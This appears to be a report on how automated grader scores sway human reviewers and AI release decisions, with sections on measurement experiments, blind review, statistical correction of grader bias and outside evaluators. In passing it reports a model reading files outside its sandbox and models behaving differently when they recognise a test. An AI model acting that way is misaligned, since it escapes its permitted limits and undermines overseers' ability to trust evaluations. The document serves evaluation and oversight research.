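Low agreement does not rule out influence either. A reviewer who believes the grader is one point too harsh and always adds a point to its score never agrees with it, but her weight on the score is still 1.

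A more informative measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which a person changes her answer to match the system's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of false news. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These rates imply that the advice changed about 10% of all decisions, roughly a quarter of them for the worse.

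How often people switch does not show whether they were right to switch. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this. Ten of them looked at cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. They measured how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. A developer could calculate these rates only for transcripts whose correct verdict it knows. Asking reviewers how much they trust the grader is no substitute, because people can distrust a system and still rely on it.

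### Hiding or shifting the score

The simplest experiment is to hide the score from reviewers for a random half of the transcripts. Randomisation makes the two halves alike on average, so a difference in their ratings shows the effect of seeing the score, even if nobody knows the correct ratings.

Suppose the grader gives a set of transcripts an average score of 7, and reviewers give them an average of 6.0 without the score and 6.6 with it. The reviewers' average moved 0.6 of the way towards the grader's, which suggests they gave the score a weight of 0.6. If their average without the score had also been 7, the averages could not be used to estimate the weight. Hiding the score therefore measures its influence best on transcripts where the grader and unaided reviewers differ.

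A developer can instead change the score by a known amount. Suppose reviewers rate transcripts from 1 to 10 after seeing either the grader's score or the same score raised by one point. If their ratings average 6.5 with the original score and 7.1 with the raised one, the extra point added 0.6 to the ratings, so the weight is 0.6. If the developer knows from other work that its grader scores half a point too high, the transmitted bias is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 points.

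The developer should tell participants beforehand that it has altered some scores, reveal which ones afterwards, and keep the altered scores out of any real release file. People who know that a score may be false will probably rely on it less, which would make the exercise underestimate the weight they usually give to scores. A developer with two graders could avoid false scores by showing each reviewer the real score from one grader, chosen at random. The difference between the two graders' scores then takes the place of the deliberate alteration.

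An experiment that only changes the score's value can miss the effect of showing a score at all. For example, GPT-4.1 tends to rate a text lower after any low earlier score, no matter how low. Both effects would show up in a comparison of three groups, where one sees no score, one sees the original score and one sees a shifted score.

### How many ratings the experiment needs

The number of independent ratings needed in each group is approximately

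n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.6, n is about 175.

Detecting an influence takes far fewer ratings than measuring it precisely. With 175 ratings per group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.18 to 1.02, so the reviewers could be giving the score little weight or copying it outright. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 3,070 ratings per group.

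Shifting the score further reduces the number of ratings needed. If a two-point shift moves the average rating by 1.2, 44 ratings per group are enough, although reviewers are more likely to notice that the score is wrong. Using the same transcripts in both groups, with different reviewers, also reduces the number. If differences between transcripts account for three quarters of the variance in ratings, comparing the two ratings of each transcript removes that part. Then 44 transcripts, each rated once in each group, would be enough to detect a difference of 0.6.

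Repeated ratings by one reviewer are not independent, because a harsh reviewer rates every transcript lower than others would. Suppose each reviewer rates 25 transcripts, always with the same version of the score, and any two of her ratings have a correlation of 0.1. The number of ratings each group needs then grows by a factor of 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, from 175 to about 595, which requires 24 reviewers. Seven reviewers could produce 175 ratings, but these would be equivalent to only about 51 independent ones.

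If each reviewer sees both versions, on different transcripts, her harshness lowers both averages and cancels out of the difference between them. But reviewers also differ in how closely they follow scores. If three reviewers give the scores weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, thousands of their ratings will be enough to establish those weights but little help in predicting a fourth reviewer's weight.

The same limit applies to transcripts. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 8,000 scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in each condition, but the 95% interval for the average change in its scores was still wide, from −1.14 to −0.25 points, because the change varied greatly between the 20 texts.

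### Recording a judgement before revealing the score

A reviewer can also rate a transcript, see the automated score and then rate it again. Psychologists measure her response with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (score − first rating)

A reviewer who moves from 5 to 6 after seeing a score of 7 has moved half of the way towards it, which is a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when the adviser sounded well qualified. A developer that describes its grader as highly accurate may therefore increase the grader's influence, whether or not the description is true.

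The formula divides by zero when the first rating equals the score, and it is unstable when the two are close. For example, a reviewer who moves from 6.9 to 7.2 after seeing a score of 7.0 gets a weight of 3. Researchers often replace weights above 1 with 1 and negative weights with 0, which can distort the average. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1, but they note that it ignores direction. If a reviewer sees a score of 6 and lowers her rating from 4 to 3, that version gives a reliance of 0.25, although she moved away from the score.

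Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend a regression instead. In its simplest form, it predicts the final rating from the first rating and the score, and adjusts for each reviewer's general tendency. The score's coefficient is its weight. This method avoids the division and uses all the ratings together.

When Rosbach and colleagues fitted such a model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the pathologists' own first estimates. Some of that weight may not reflect influence. If the first estimates contained random errors, the AI's estimate could help predict the second estimates even if no pathologist had looked at it, because it contained additional information about the images. Researchers could measure this effect with a group that repeats the task without AI. Randomly shifting the score also solves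 the problem, because the shift is unrelated to the content of the image or transcript.

Asking people for a first judgement changes the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. *Who Goes First? (2022)*, a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had first recorded a provisional answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice, at least in part. Such experiments will probably underestimate the score's influence on a developer's staff if they normally open the transcript and the score together.

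### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

When a score triggers a label or a verdict, a developer can study the score's influence without changing the review process. Suppose the developer labels a transcript "concerning" whenever the average of many grader runs reaches 5. Reviewers confirm serious misconduct in 30% of the transcripts just below 5 and in 45% of those just above. If the trend in confirmation rates on either side of 5 would explain 3 points of that 15-point difference, the label seems to have added about 12 points.

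This comparison assumes that transcripts on either side of the cut-off are otherwise alike. That assumption fails if staff rerun a failing evaluation until it passes. It also fails if labelled transcripts go to more experienced reviewers, because the reviewers would then differ as well as the label.

The result applies only near the cut-off, where the score barely changes, so it measures the effect of the label. The scores also have to be finely graded. If a grader gives only whole numbers, transcripts with a 4 and a 5 may differ in substance, and reviewers would have good reason to treat them differently. To study whole releases, a developer would need many models that narrowly passed or failed. For Larch's developer, that would mean dozens with averages close to 2.5.

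### Separating the number from the selection

None of these comparisons captures the whole influence of a score that has also determined which transcripts people read. Both groups may be working from the grader's selection. To separate the two effects, a developer can vary them independently, in four groups. Each group estimates the average for all of Larch's transcripts, and the results here are invented:

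| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts drawn at random | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Transcripts chosen by the grader | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Showing reviewers the score lowers the estimate by 0.3 when the transcripts are random. Letting the grader choose the transcripts lowers it by 0.2 when the score is hidden. Doing both lowers it by 0.6, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because reviewers who never see the grader's worst mistakes have less reason to doubt it. Hiding the score but still letting the grader choose the transcripts would leave a third of the total effect.

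Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, made a similar separation at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited online checked the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The researchers tested ten forms of help from an AI fact-checker, each with different raters. Some raters saw only the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, while others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence.

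The researchers focused on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority verdict of unaided people was correct for 71.3%. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. Seeing only the evidence it selected helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. The evidence a grader selects can therefore be useful even when its conclusion is misleading.

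As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a conclusion became harmful. A developer would therefore have to repeat its measurements as its reviewers and graders change.

### How reviewers' habits distort an experiment

Randomly choosing which transcripts come with a score can still misestimate the scores' influence. The usual analysis assumes that a reviewer's decision on one transcript does not depend on whether she saw scores for others, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people's habits can violate this assumption, and they model three ways this could happen.

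An experiment that shows scores on only some transcripts can underestimate their influence, because a reviewer who sees scores occasionally may ignore them to keep her judgements consistent, but rely on them once they are always there. Suppose she would disagree with the grader on 20% of transcripts if she didn't see its scores. If she follows the grader in 50% of those disagreements when half her transcripts come with a score, as in the experiment, the scores change 10% of her verdicts on the transcripts that have them. If she follows it in 70% when every transcript has a score, as in everyday use, they change 14%.

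Limited capacity has the opposite effect. A reviewer with time to investigate only a few warnings responds to a smaller share of them as they become more frequent, so an experiment that hides half the warnings would overestimate how strongly she responds to each one in everyday use.

Reviewers may also lose trust in a grader after seeing its mistakes, and experiments that shift scores add mistakes deliberately. This problem may be small, since Beck and colleagues found that early wrong suggestions had no clear effect on how people handled later ones.

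Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County data, dividing the real judge's cases among simulated judges. Changing how many printouts each simulated judge received altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulations show how such habits could affect the estimate, but not whether the real judge had them. Imai and colleagues had tested for spillover between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test changed only the order of the cases, not the share with a printout, so it could not detect a habit that depends on that share.

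The remedy is to assign each reviewer to one condition, so that some always see scores and others never do. This matches everyday use but requires many more reviewers, because differences in their harshness no longer cancel out. A team of ten would have only five in each group. A developer with more reviewers could assign them to see scores for none, half or all of their transcripts, and check whether the weight they give scores changes with how often they see them.

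### From transcripts to a release decision

A developer makes too few releases to measure the automated score's influence by randomly choosing the releases for which decision-makers see it. Suppose the developer would approve 90% of models if decision-makers saw the score and 70% if they didn't. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 60 releases in each group. At four releases a year, the experiment would last 30 years, and the models and reviewers would change too much in that time to stay comparable.

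A developer can collect enough judgements of single transcripts to measure the score's influence on them, but must then work out what they imply for the release. Larch's transcripts deserved a 2.8, its grader scored them 0.7 too low, and the limit was 2.5. The reviewers' estimate would therefore fall below the limit if they gave the score a weight of more than 0.43. A measured weight of 0.6 would suggest that the bias changed the outcome. However, if the interval ran from 0.18 to 1.02, the experiment would show that the score influenced reviewers, but not whether it did so enough to let Larch pass. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude 0.43 would take more than 1,000 ratings per group.

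This calculation assumes that reviewers treat real transcripts as they treated those in the exercise, that they combine their ratings as expected, and that the executive follows the rule. The executive may see only the word "pass", and the transcript exercise did not test the influence of that word.

Parallel panels resemble the real decision more closely. The developer gives several panels a full dossier on the same model and asks each to approve, restrict, delay or reject it. The dossiers differ only in the automated score and everything derived from it, including the summary, the choice of transcripts and the pass verdict. If only the number changed, the dossier could still contain excerpts chosen for their high scores, which would expose the panel to some of the original grader's judgement.

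Each panel produces only one decision, however many people sit on it. If nine of ten panels approved Larch with a score of 2.1 and four of ten approved it with a 2.8, the difference would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.06 on Fisher's exact test). Members should therefore also record numerical ratings, which give more information than a vote, and should do so before they confer, because discussion makes later ratings dependent on one another.

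The panels should include safety staff from other teams or outside evaluators, and should work before the real decision is known. One group of panels should receive the actual dossier. If most of them disagree with the real decision-makers, the exercise has probably left out something important, such as the launch date or the staff's own use of the model. If most agree, the comparison with the other dossiers becomes more credible, although agreement on one release is weak evidence. The developer should decide beforehand what to do if a panel finds a serious fault that the real reviewers missed.

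It is unclear whether any developer has published such a measurement for its own release decisions. Jain and colleagues give the closest example, but their raters judged single sentences and had no influence on a release decision.

### Records for a later audit

An auditor cannot reconstruct a reviewer's independent opinion after she has seen the score. The developer has to record it at the time, together with:

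- every automated score, including those from repeated and discarded runs, with the version of the grader and its instructions;
- who saw which score and when, including scores that appeared in summaries, meetings or messages;
- how staff chose the transcripts for review, and each transcript's chance of selection;
- which transcripts each reviewer opened, in what order and for how long;
- each reviewer's first rating, later ratings and reasons for any change;
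- every version of the summary, and the dossier that the final decision-makers received;
- the release rule, the planned launch date, and when staff set or changed either.

If an auditor knows each transcript's chance of being selected for review, they can weight the reviewed transcripts to represent the full set. Discarded runs show whether staff repeated a test until the model passed. An auditor also needs access to the original transcripts and grader to correct a fault and calculate what the score should have been. Researchers could study Allegheny County's faulty scores only because they could compare them with the correct ones.

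Access logs will miss some exposure to the scores, since a colleague may tell a reviewer that the model passed. When reviewers record their first rating, they should therefore also note what they have already heard about the results.

Measuring a score's influence takes an experiment, even when the records are complete. Records might show that a reviewer saw a score of 2.1 on Tuesday and lowered her estimate from 2.8 to 2.4 on Wednesday, but she may also have read ten reassuring transcripts in between. If the developer had randomly chosen which reviewers saw the score on Tuesday, an auditor could compare her change with those of reviewers who read the same transcripts but didn't see the score.

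## Review arrangements that limit a score's influence

If reviewers rely too heavily on a grader, the developer can change the order of their work, the transcripts they read or the score itself. It can also bring in other graders or outside evaluators. Each change prevents some of the ways a biased score can affect the release decision, but not all of them.

### Judging before seeing the score

In blind review, reviewers record a rating before they see the grader's score, so the score cannot influence that rating. The evidence for this practice comes from studies in other fields, such as *Who Goes First?* in clinical imaging. Tan and colleagues recommend asking for the human judgement before showing the AI's reasons, but they did not test this.

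The developer then has to decide how to use the two ratings. Averaging them keeps half of the grader's bias. Blind readers would have given Larch a 2.8 and the grader gave it a 2.1, so the average is 2.45 and Larch just passes. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes separate limits in its framework for using language models in fields such as criminal justice. A system is ready for release only if the human score and the grader's score each meet their own threshold, both overall and on every aspect of quality. Larch would fail under such a rule, whatever the grader's score, because the readers' 2.8 is over the limit.

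Separate limits also weaken the default effect, because a good automated score no longer counts as a pass that reviewers have to overturn. However, a grader that is too harsh can still block a good model by itself. Komarla and Szymanski also let a team disregard the human scores if reviewers agree too little. The team could then be relying on the grader alone for the most contested behaviour, which probably needs the closest human review.

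Blind review adds little work if reviewers would have read the transcripts anyway, but it is hard to maintain for a whole release because staff talk to each other and news of a good result spreads quickly. It also can't undo what reviewers learned from the grader on earlier models. Vicente and Matute's participants similarly kept making an AI's errors after they stopped receiving its help.

### Reading transcripts the grader passed

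To keep the grader's flags from deciding everything people review, the developer has to give them some transcripts that the grader did not flag. In the earlier example, a reader needed to read about 700 of these for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 117 hours, or three weeks of work.

The developer can use this time better by sampling some transcripts more heavily than others, provided that it records each one's chance of selection. Suppose people read one in five of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold for flagging and one in 50 of the rest. Each bad transcript they find in the first group then counts as five in the estimated total, and each one in the second group counts as 50. The estimate is right on average, but finding a single bad transcript in the second group changes it a lot.

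Some review time has to go to having more than one person read the same transcript, because readers disagree. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five sets of real ratings. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per example. If only the majority's verdict mattered, it was better to have many examples with a few raters each. A developer measuring its grader's average bias is closer to the second case, but it needs more readers per transcript when the release depends on a few borderline transcripts.

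### Correcting the score with human labels

With blind labels from a random sample, the developer can also correct the score before anyone uses it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for a grader that gives pass/fail verdicts, building on a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests.

Suppose Larch's developer replaces its ten-point scale with a verdict of honest or deceptive, and requires at least 85% of transcripts to be graded honest. The grader grades 860 of 1,000 transcripts (86%) as honest, so Larch qualifies. Experts then label another 300 transcripts, drawn at random from the same scenarios, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They find 240 honest and 60 deceptive. The grader grades 234 of the 240 honest transcripts (97.5%) and 24 of the 60 deceptive ones (40%) as honest.

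Let h be the share of transcripts that are really honest. The grader passes 97.5% of that share and 40% of the rest, so

0.86 = 0.975h + 0.40(1 − h)

h = (0.86 − 0.40) / (0.975 − 0.40) = 0.80

The corrected figure is 80%, and Larch fails. The developer can't subtract six points from every model's pass rate, because the bias depends on the model. This grader would score a perfectly honest model too low, at 97.5%, and it overstates honesty only for models that are less than about 94% honest.

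Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. It adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the sample to the grader's average over all the transcripts. The grader passed 258 of the 300 labelled transcripts (86%) and the experts passed 240 (80%), so the estimate is 86% − 6% = 80%. The method also works for numerical scores. If blind experts rated a random sample of Larch's original transcripts 0.7 points higher on average than the grader did, the developer would add 0.7 to the grader's average of 2.1.

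The methods differ in precision:

| Method | Estimated share of honest transcripts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's 1,000 verdicts, uncorrected | 86% | ±2.2 points |
| 300 human labels alone | 80% | ±4.5 points |
| Correction for the grader's error rates | 80% | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | ±4.1 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin of error, but the true value falls outside it. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a grader that passed 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. The usual 95% intervals around the grader's raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

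Correcting for error rates gives a wider margin than using the human labels alone, because the 40% figure rests on only 60 deceptive transcripts. With prediction-powered inference, adding the grader's 1,000 verdicts makes the margin only slightly narrower than it is with the human labels alone. This may be common. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for its corrected results to be more precise than results from the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A developer with a few hundred blind labels should therefore first check the results from those labels alone.

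The methods also differ when a developer reuses old labels for a new model. If only half of the transcripts from Larch's successor are honest, the same grader would pass about 69% of all the transcripts. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the six points estimated from the old labels and give 63%, while the error-rate correction would give the right answer, 50%. But that correction is reliable only if the grader makes the same mistakes with both models. If the successor deceives more subtly, so that the grader passes 60% of its deceptive transcripts, the corrected figure would be 67%. Fresh labels for each release avoid both errors but take more expert time.

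Even a perfect correction only makes the score match what experts would have given the same transcripts, so it cannot remove error from evaluation awareness, where models behave differently because they recognize a test. The direction of this error is also hard to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", a form of reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the scores remained useful for comparing models.

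### Why the labels must be blind

Now suppose the experts see the grader's verdict beside each of the 300 transcripts and therefore accept half of its mistakes. They label 12 of the 24 deceptive transcripts it passed as honest, and three of the six honest ones it failed as deceptive. By their labels, 249 transcripts (83%) are honest, and the grader passes 24% of the deceptive ones instead of 40%. Both methods then give Larch a score of 83%, so half of the six-point bias remains. If the experts accepted all of the grader's mistakes, the correction would not change the score.

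The contaminated result would also look more reliable. Because the grader seems to make fewer mistakes, the margin of error for the error-rate correction shrinks from 6.3 points to 4.2. A larger sample would shrink it further without removing any of the bias. Schroeder and colleagues observed this effect when GPT-4 appeared much more accurate against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

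Blind labels can also be wrong if the reviewers' instructions are incomplete. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* gives the example of a chatbot that explains who can claim a public benefit but omits the deadline. A reviewer told to check only the eligibility rules would pass the answer, and so would five reviewers with the same instructions. The article also cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-written texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another.

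Developers have begun to recommend checking automated scores against human experts' judgement. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. These tests help it decide whether a model is ready and which safeguards it needs. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advises developers to start by defining what they want to measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting the uncertainty. In separate advice to researchers, Anthropic suggests calibrating graders on expert labels, reporting how closely the two agree, considering a scoring model other than those being tested, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand.

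This is good advice, but agreement can be high even when a grader has a serious fault. In the blind sample, Larch's grader and the experts agreed on 270 of 300 transcripts, or 90%, but the grader passed 40% of the deceptive ones. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) sets out a fuller reporting standard, which includes the direction and size of the bias, how often scores cross a range of thresholds, and how reliable the human ratings are. It also calls for confirming the result on separate data if staff have tuned the grader, because they could otherwise adjust its instructions until it matched one set of labels and then present the match as validation.

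Validation affects a release only if somebody uses the measured bias to correct the figure in the summary or to change the decision rule.

### Graders from several providers

Using another company's model as the grader can remove self-preference. Komarla and Szymanski advise choosing a grader from a different family than the model it grades, with a reasoning setting at least as high. They accept that cost or availability may prevent this. A developer with an unreleased model faces a further obstacle, because sending thousands of transcripts to a competitor would reveal a good deal about the model.

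A panel reduces the errors that its graders don't share. If three graders score a model correctly and a fourth, from the model's provider, scores it 0.4 points too high, the panel's average is only 0.1 points too high. If all four also overrate confident prose by 0.5 points, the average is 0.6 points too high, and adding more graders who also overrate it by that much can't reduce the error below 0.5.

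Leaving out the grader from each model's own provider removes the 0.4-point error, but it creates a smaller problem when a developer compares models, because a different set of graders scores each model and some sets are stricter than others. Afrasyab therefore treats the resulting rankings as a check on the original result rather than a corrected ranking.

How a panel combines its votes may matter as much as who is on it. In Afrasyab's medical test, four graders and a strict clinician judged the same 50 responses. The panel passed 16 responses that the clinician rejected when two votes were enough for a pass, but only eight when all four graders had to agree. Grok 4.3 alone did almost as well as the unanimous panel, passing nine. By a more lenient clinician's standard, however, requiring all four votes wrongly failed nine responses instead of three. With so few responses, none of these differences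 is certain.

Disagreement within a panel of graders can help people choose which responses to review. The four graders split on 13 responses, and the strict clinician rejected ten of these. The clinician also rejected all six responses that the graders unanimously failed. A developer that accepted the unanimous verdicts and had the clinician read only the split cases would catch 16 of the 24 responses that the clinician considered unsafe. The graders had unanimously passed the other eight, so people would find those only by reading responses at random.

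### Directing human effort

Selective review assigns people to the parts of a case where their judgement is most useful. Komarla and Szymanski choose those parts by comparing human and automated scores. People keep reviewing any aspect of quality on which the scores are far apart, while the automated grader can handle the rest in later rounds.

Tan and colleagues' results count against that rule. When they had people review the two aspects of a paper on which they expected AI and human ratings to differ most, their predictions of the paper's average score were off by 0.08 to 0.14 points more than under their own rule. Their own rule ignores any constant gap between AI and human ratings, which a calculation can remove.

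When choosing three aspects for people to check, their rule picked the same three for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, originality and significance. A fixed checklist would therefore have worked just as well. Having people always check ethics too added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. A developer could likewise require people to review a few severe kinds of behaviour in every model, whatever the grader's scores.

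However, Tan and colleagues could not recruit enough human decision-makers, so they used a statistical model instead to predict each paper's score from the available ratings. The model had learned from past papers how to correct for the AI's inflated ratings. An area chair who received three human ratings and seven automated ones would not have had that training, and might accept the automated ratings without correcting them. The study therefore shows how much useful information the ratings contain, but not how well people would use it.

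Tan and colleagues say that their statistical model must be tested in a trial with real reviewers, which should also measure automation bias, before any consequential use. They say that using the model to accept or reject papers automatically would be a misuse. They also want the person who decides to see which aspects nobody checked and to be able to order a full review. The automated rating is the only evidence for those unchecked aspects, so all of its bias remains unless somebody corrects it.

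### Claude's review of a system card

Anthropic has tried using a model to check the document that summarises the evidence. For the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section. The model also had access to many internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment, and could direct other AI agents to help. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out significant concerns, and requested a short opinion it could publish.

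It also told the model to avoid reading, or anchoring on, discussion of earlier reviews of this kind, and pointed out where the model might come across "spoilers". This is a narrow form of blind review. It kept earlier reviewers' opinions from the model, but the draft showed the model Anthropic's scores and conclusions from the start.

Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate and "unusually candid", and reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the data. Its reservations were about what the draft left out:

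- Staff had grouped the incident in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox with two other observations, which the card covered only in aggregate.
- The card did not mention a borderline audit result on sensitive content, which was within the range of random variation.
- The list of the audit's blind spots omitted some that staff had identified, such as having few scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours.

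Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and published its reply. It needed permission from third parties to describe the two other observations, and considered both less worrying than the sandbox incident. It had left out the audit result because that result was within random variation. It replied that the blind spots staff had discussed were mainly behaviours too rare to measure well with any feasible number of test sessions, which it regards as an inherent limit of such testing.

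The first two replies are reasonable, although an outsider can't check the first. The third is less convincing. More sessions of the same kind may not help with very rare behaviour, but a developer with few scenarios for testing it can write more, including some that make the behaviour more likely.

The exercise is useful for catching omissions. Readers of the card learned of two observations they would otherwise have missed, and few people would have time to compare a long draft with months of internal messages. But the exercise tests whether the card matches what staff believed, and staff formed those beliefs partly from the automated scores. If the scores were biased and everyone at Anthropic trusted them, a card that accurately reflected staff beliefs would contain the same bias.

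Mythos 5 was also poorly placed to discover such a bias. Besides being a related model from the same company, it was the judge in the behavioural audit and one of the investigators that ran it, so if it had missed a fault in the transcripts, it might well miss it again. Mythos 5's report ends with a statement that it is a different model from the ones under evaluation. The new model therefore did not directly assess itself, but Mythos 5 could still repeat its own oversights. A model from another provider would be more independent, though Anthropic would have to show a competitor's model its internal messages. An easier test would be to remove the description of a known problem from the draft and check whether the reviewer flags the omission.

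### Outside evaluators

People who don't work for the developer have less reason to favour a launch. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

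In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A delay may not affect the release decision if OpenAI's executives see the findings in time, but outsiders might not learn of an objection until the model is in use.

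Access to the developer's files doesn't by itself give an evaluator independent evidence. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Mythos 5.1, and the main measure in its October assessment was Anthropic's capability index. An evaluator who reads the developer's scores can find mistakes in the reasoning or results the developer left out. But if the graders are biased, the evaluator may well repeat their errors.

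Outside evaluators who run their own tests can find problems that the developer's tests missed. Anthropic states that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and a milder incident in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. After the sandbox incident, the outside evaluator searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. These cases are good evidence for separate testing, though they don't show how many problems outside evaluators also miss.

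In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic obtained more independent evidence by each running its own internal safety evaluations on the other's models. A fault in one company's tests would not automatically appear in the other's. But the models were already public, so the results came too late to influence their release.

An evaluator's independence also depends on money and future access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to continue has some reason to avoid a damaging conclusion, even if it has the right to publish. Redactions can also weaken that right, as when Anthropic withheld most of what METR had found most informative in its October assessment.

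Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff can more easily notice missing evidence, but they are also exposed to the developer's scores and expectations. They will probably hear that a model passed before testing it themselves. To avoid this, they could select transcripts at random, have their own readers judge them, and record a provisional view before opening the developer's results. This would take time just before a launch, when the developer has the least to spare, so their agreement with the developer would have to reserve that time in advance.
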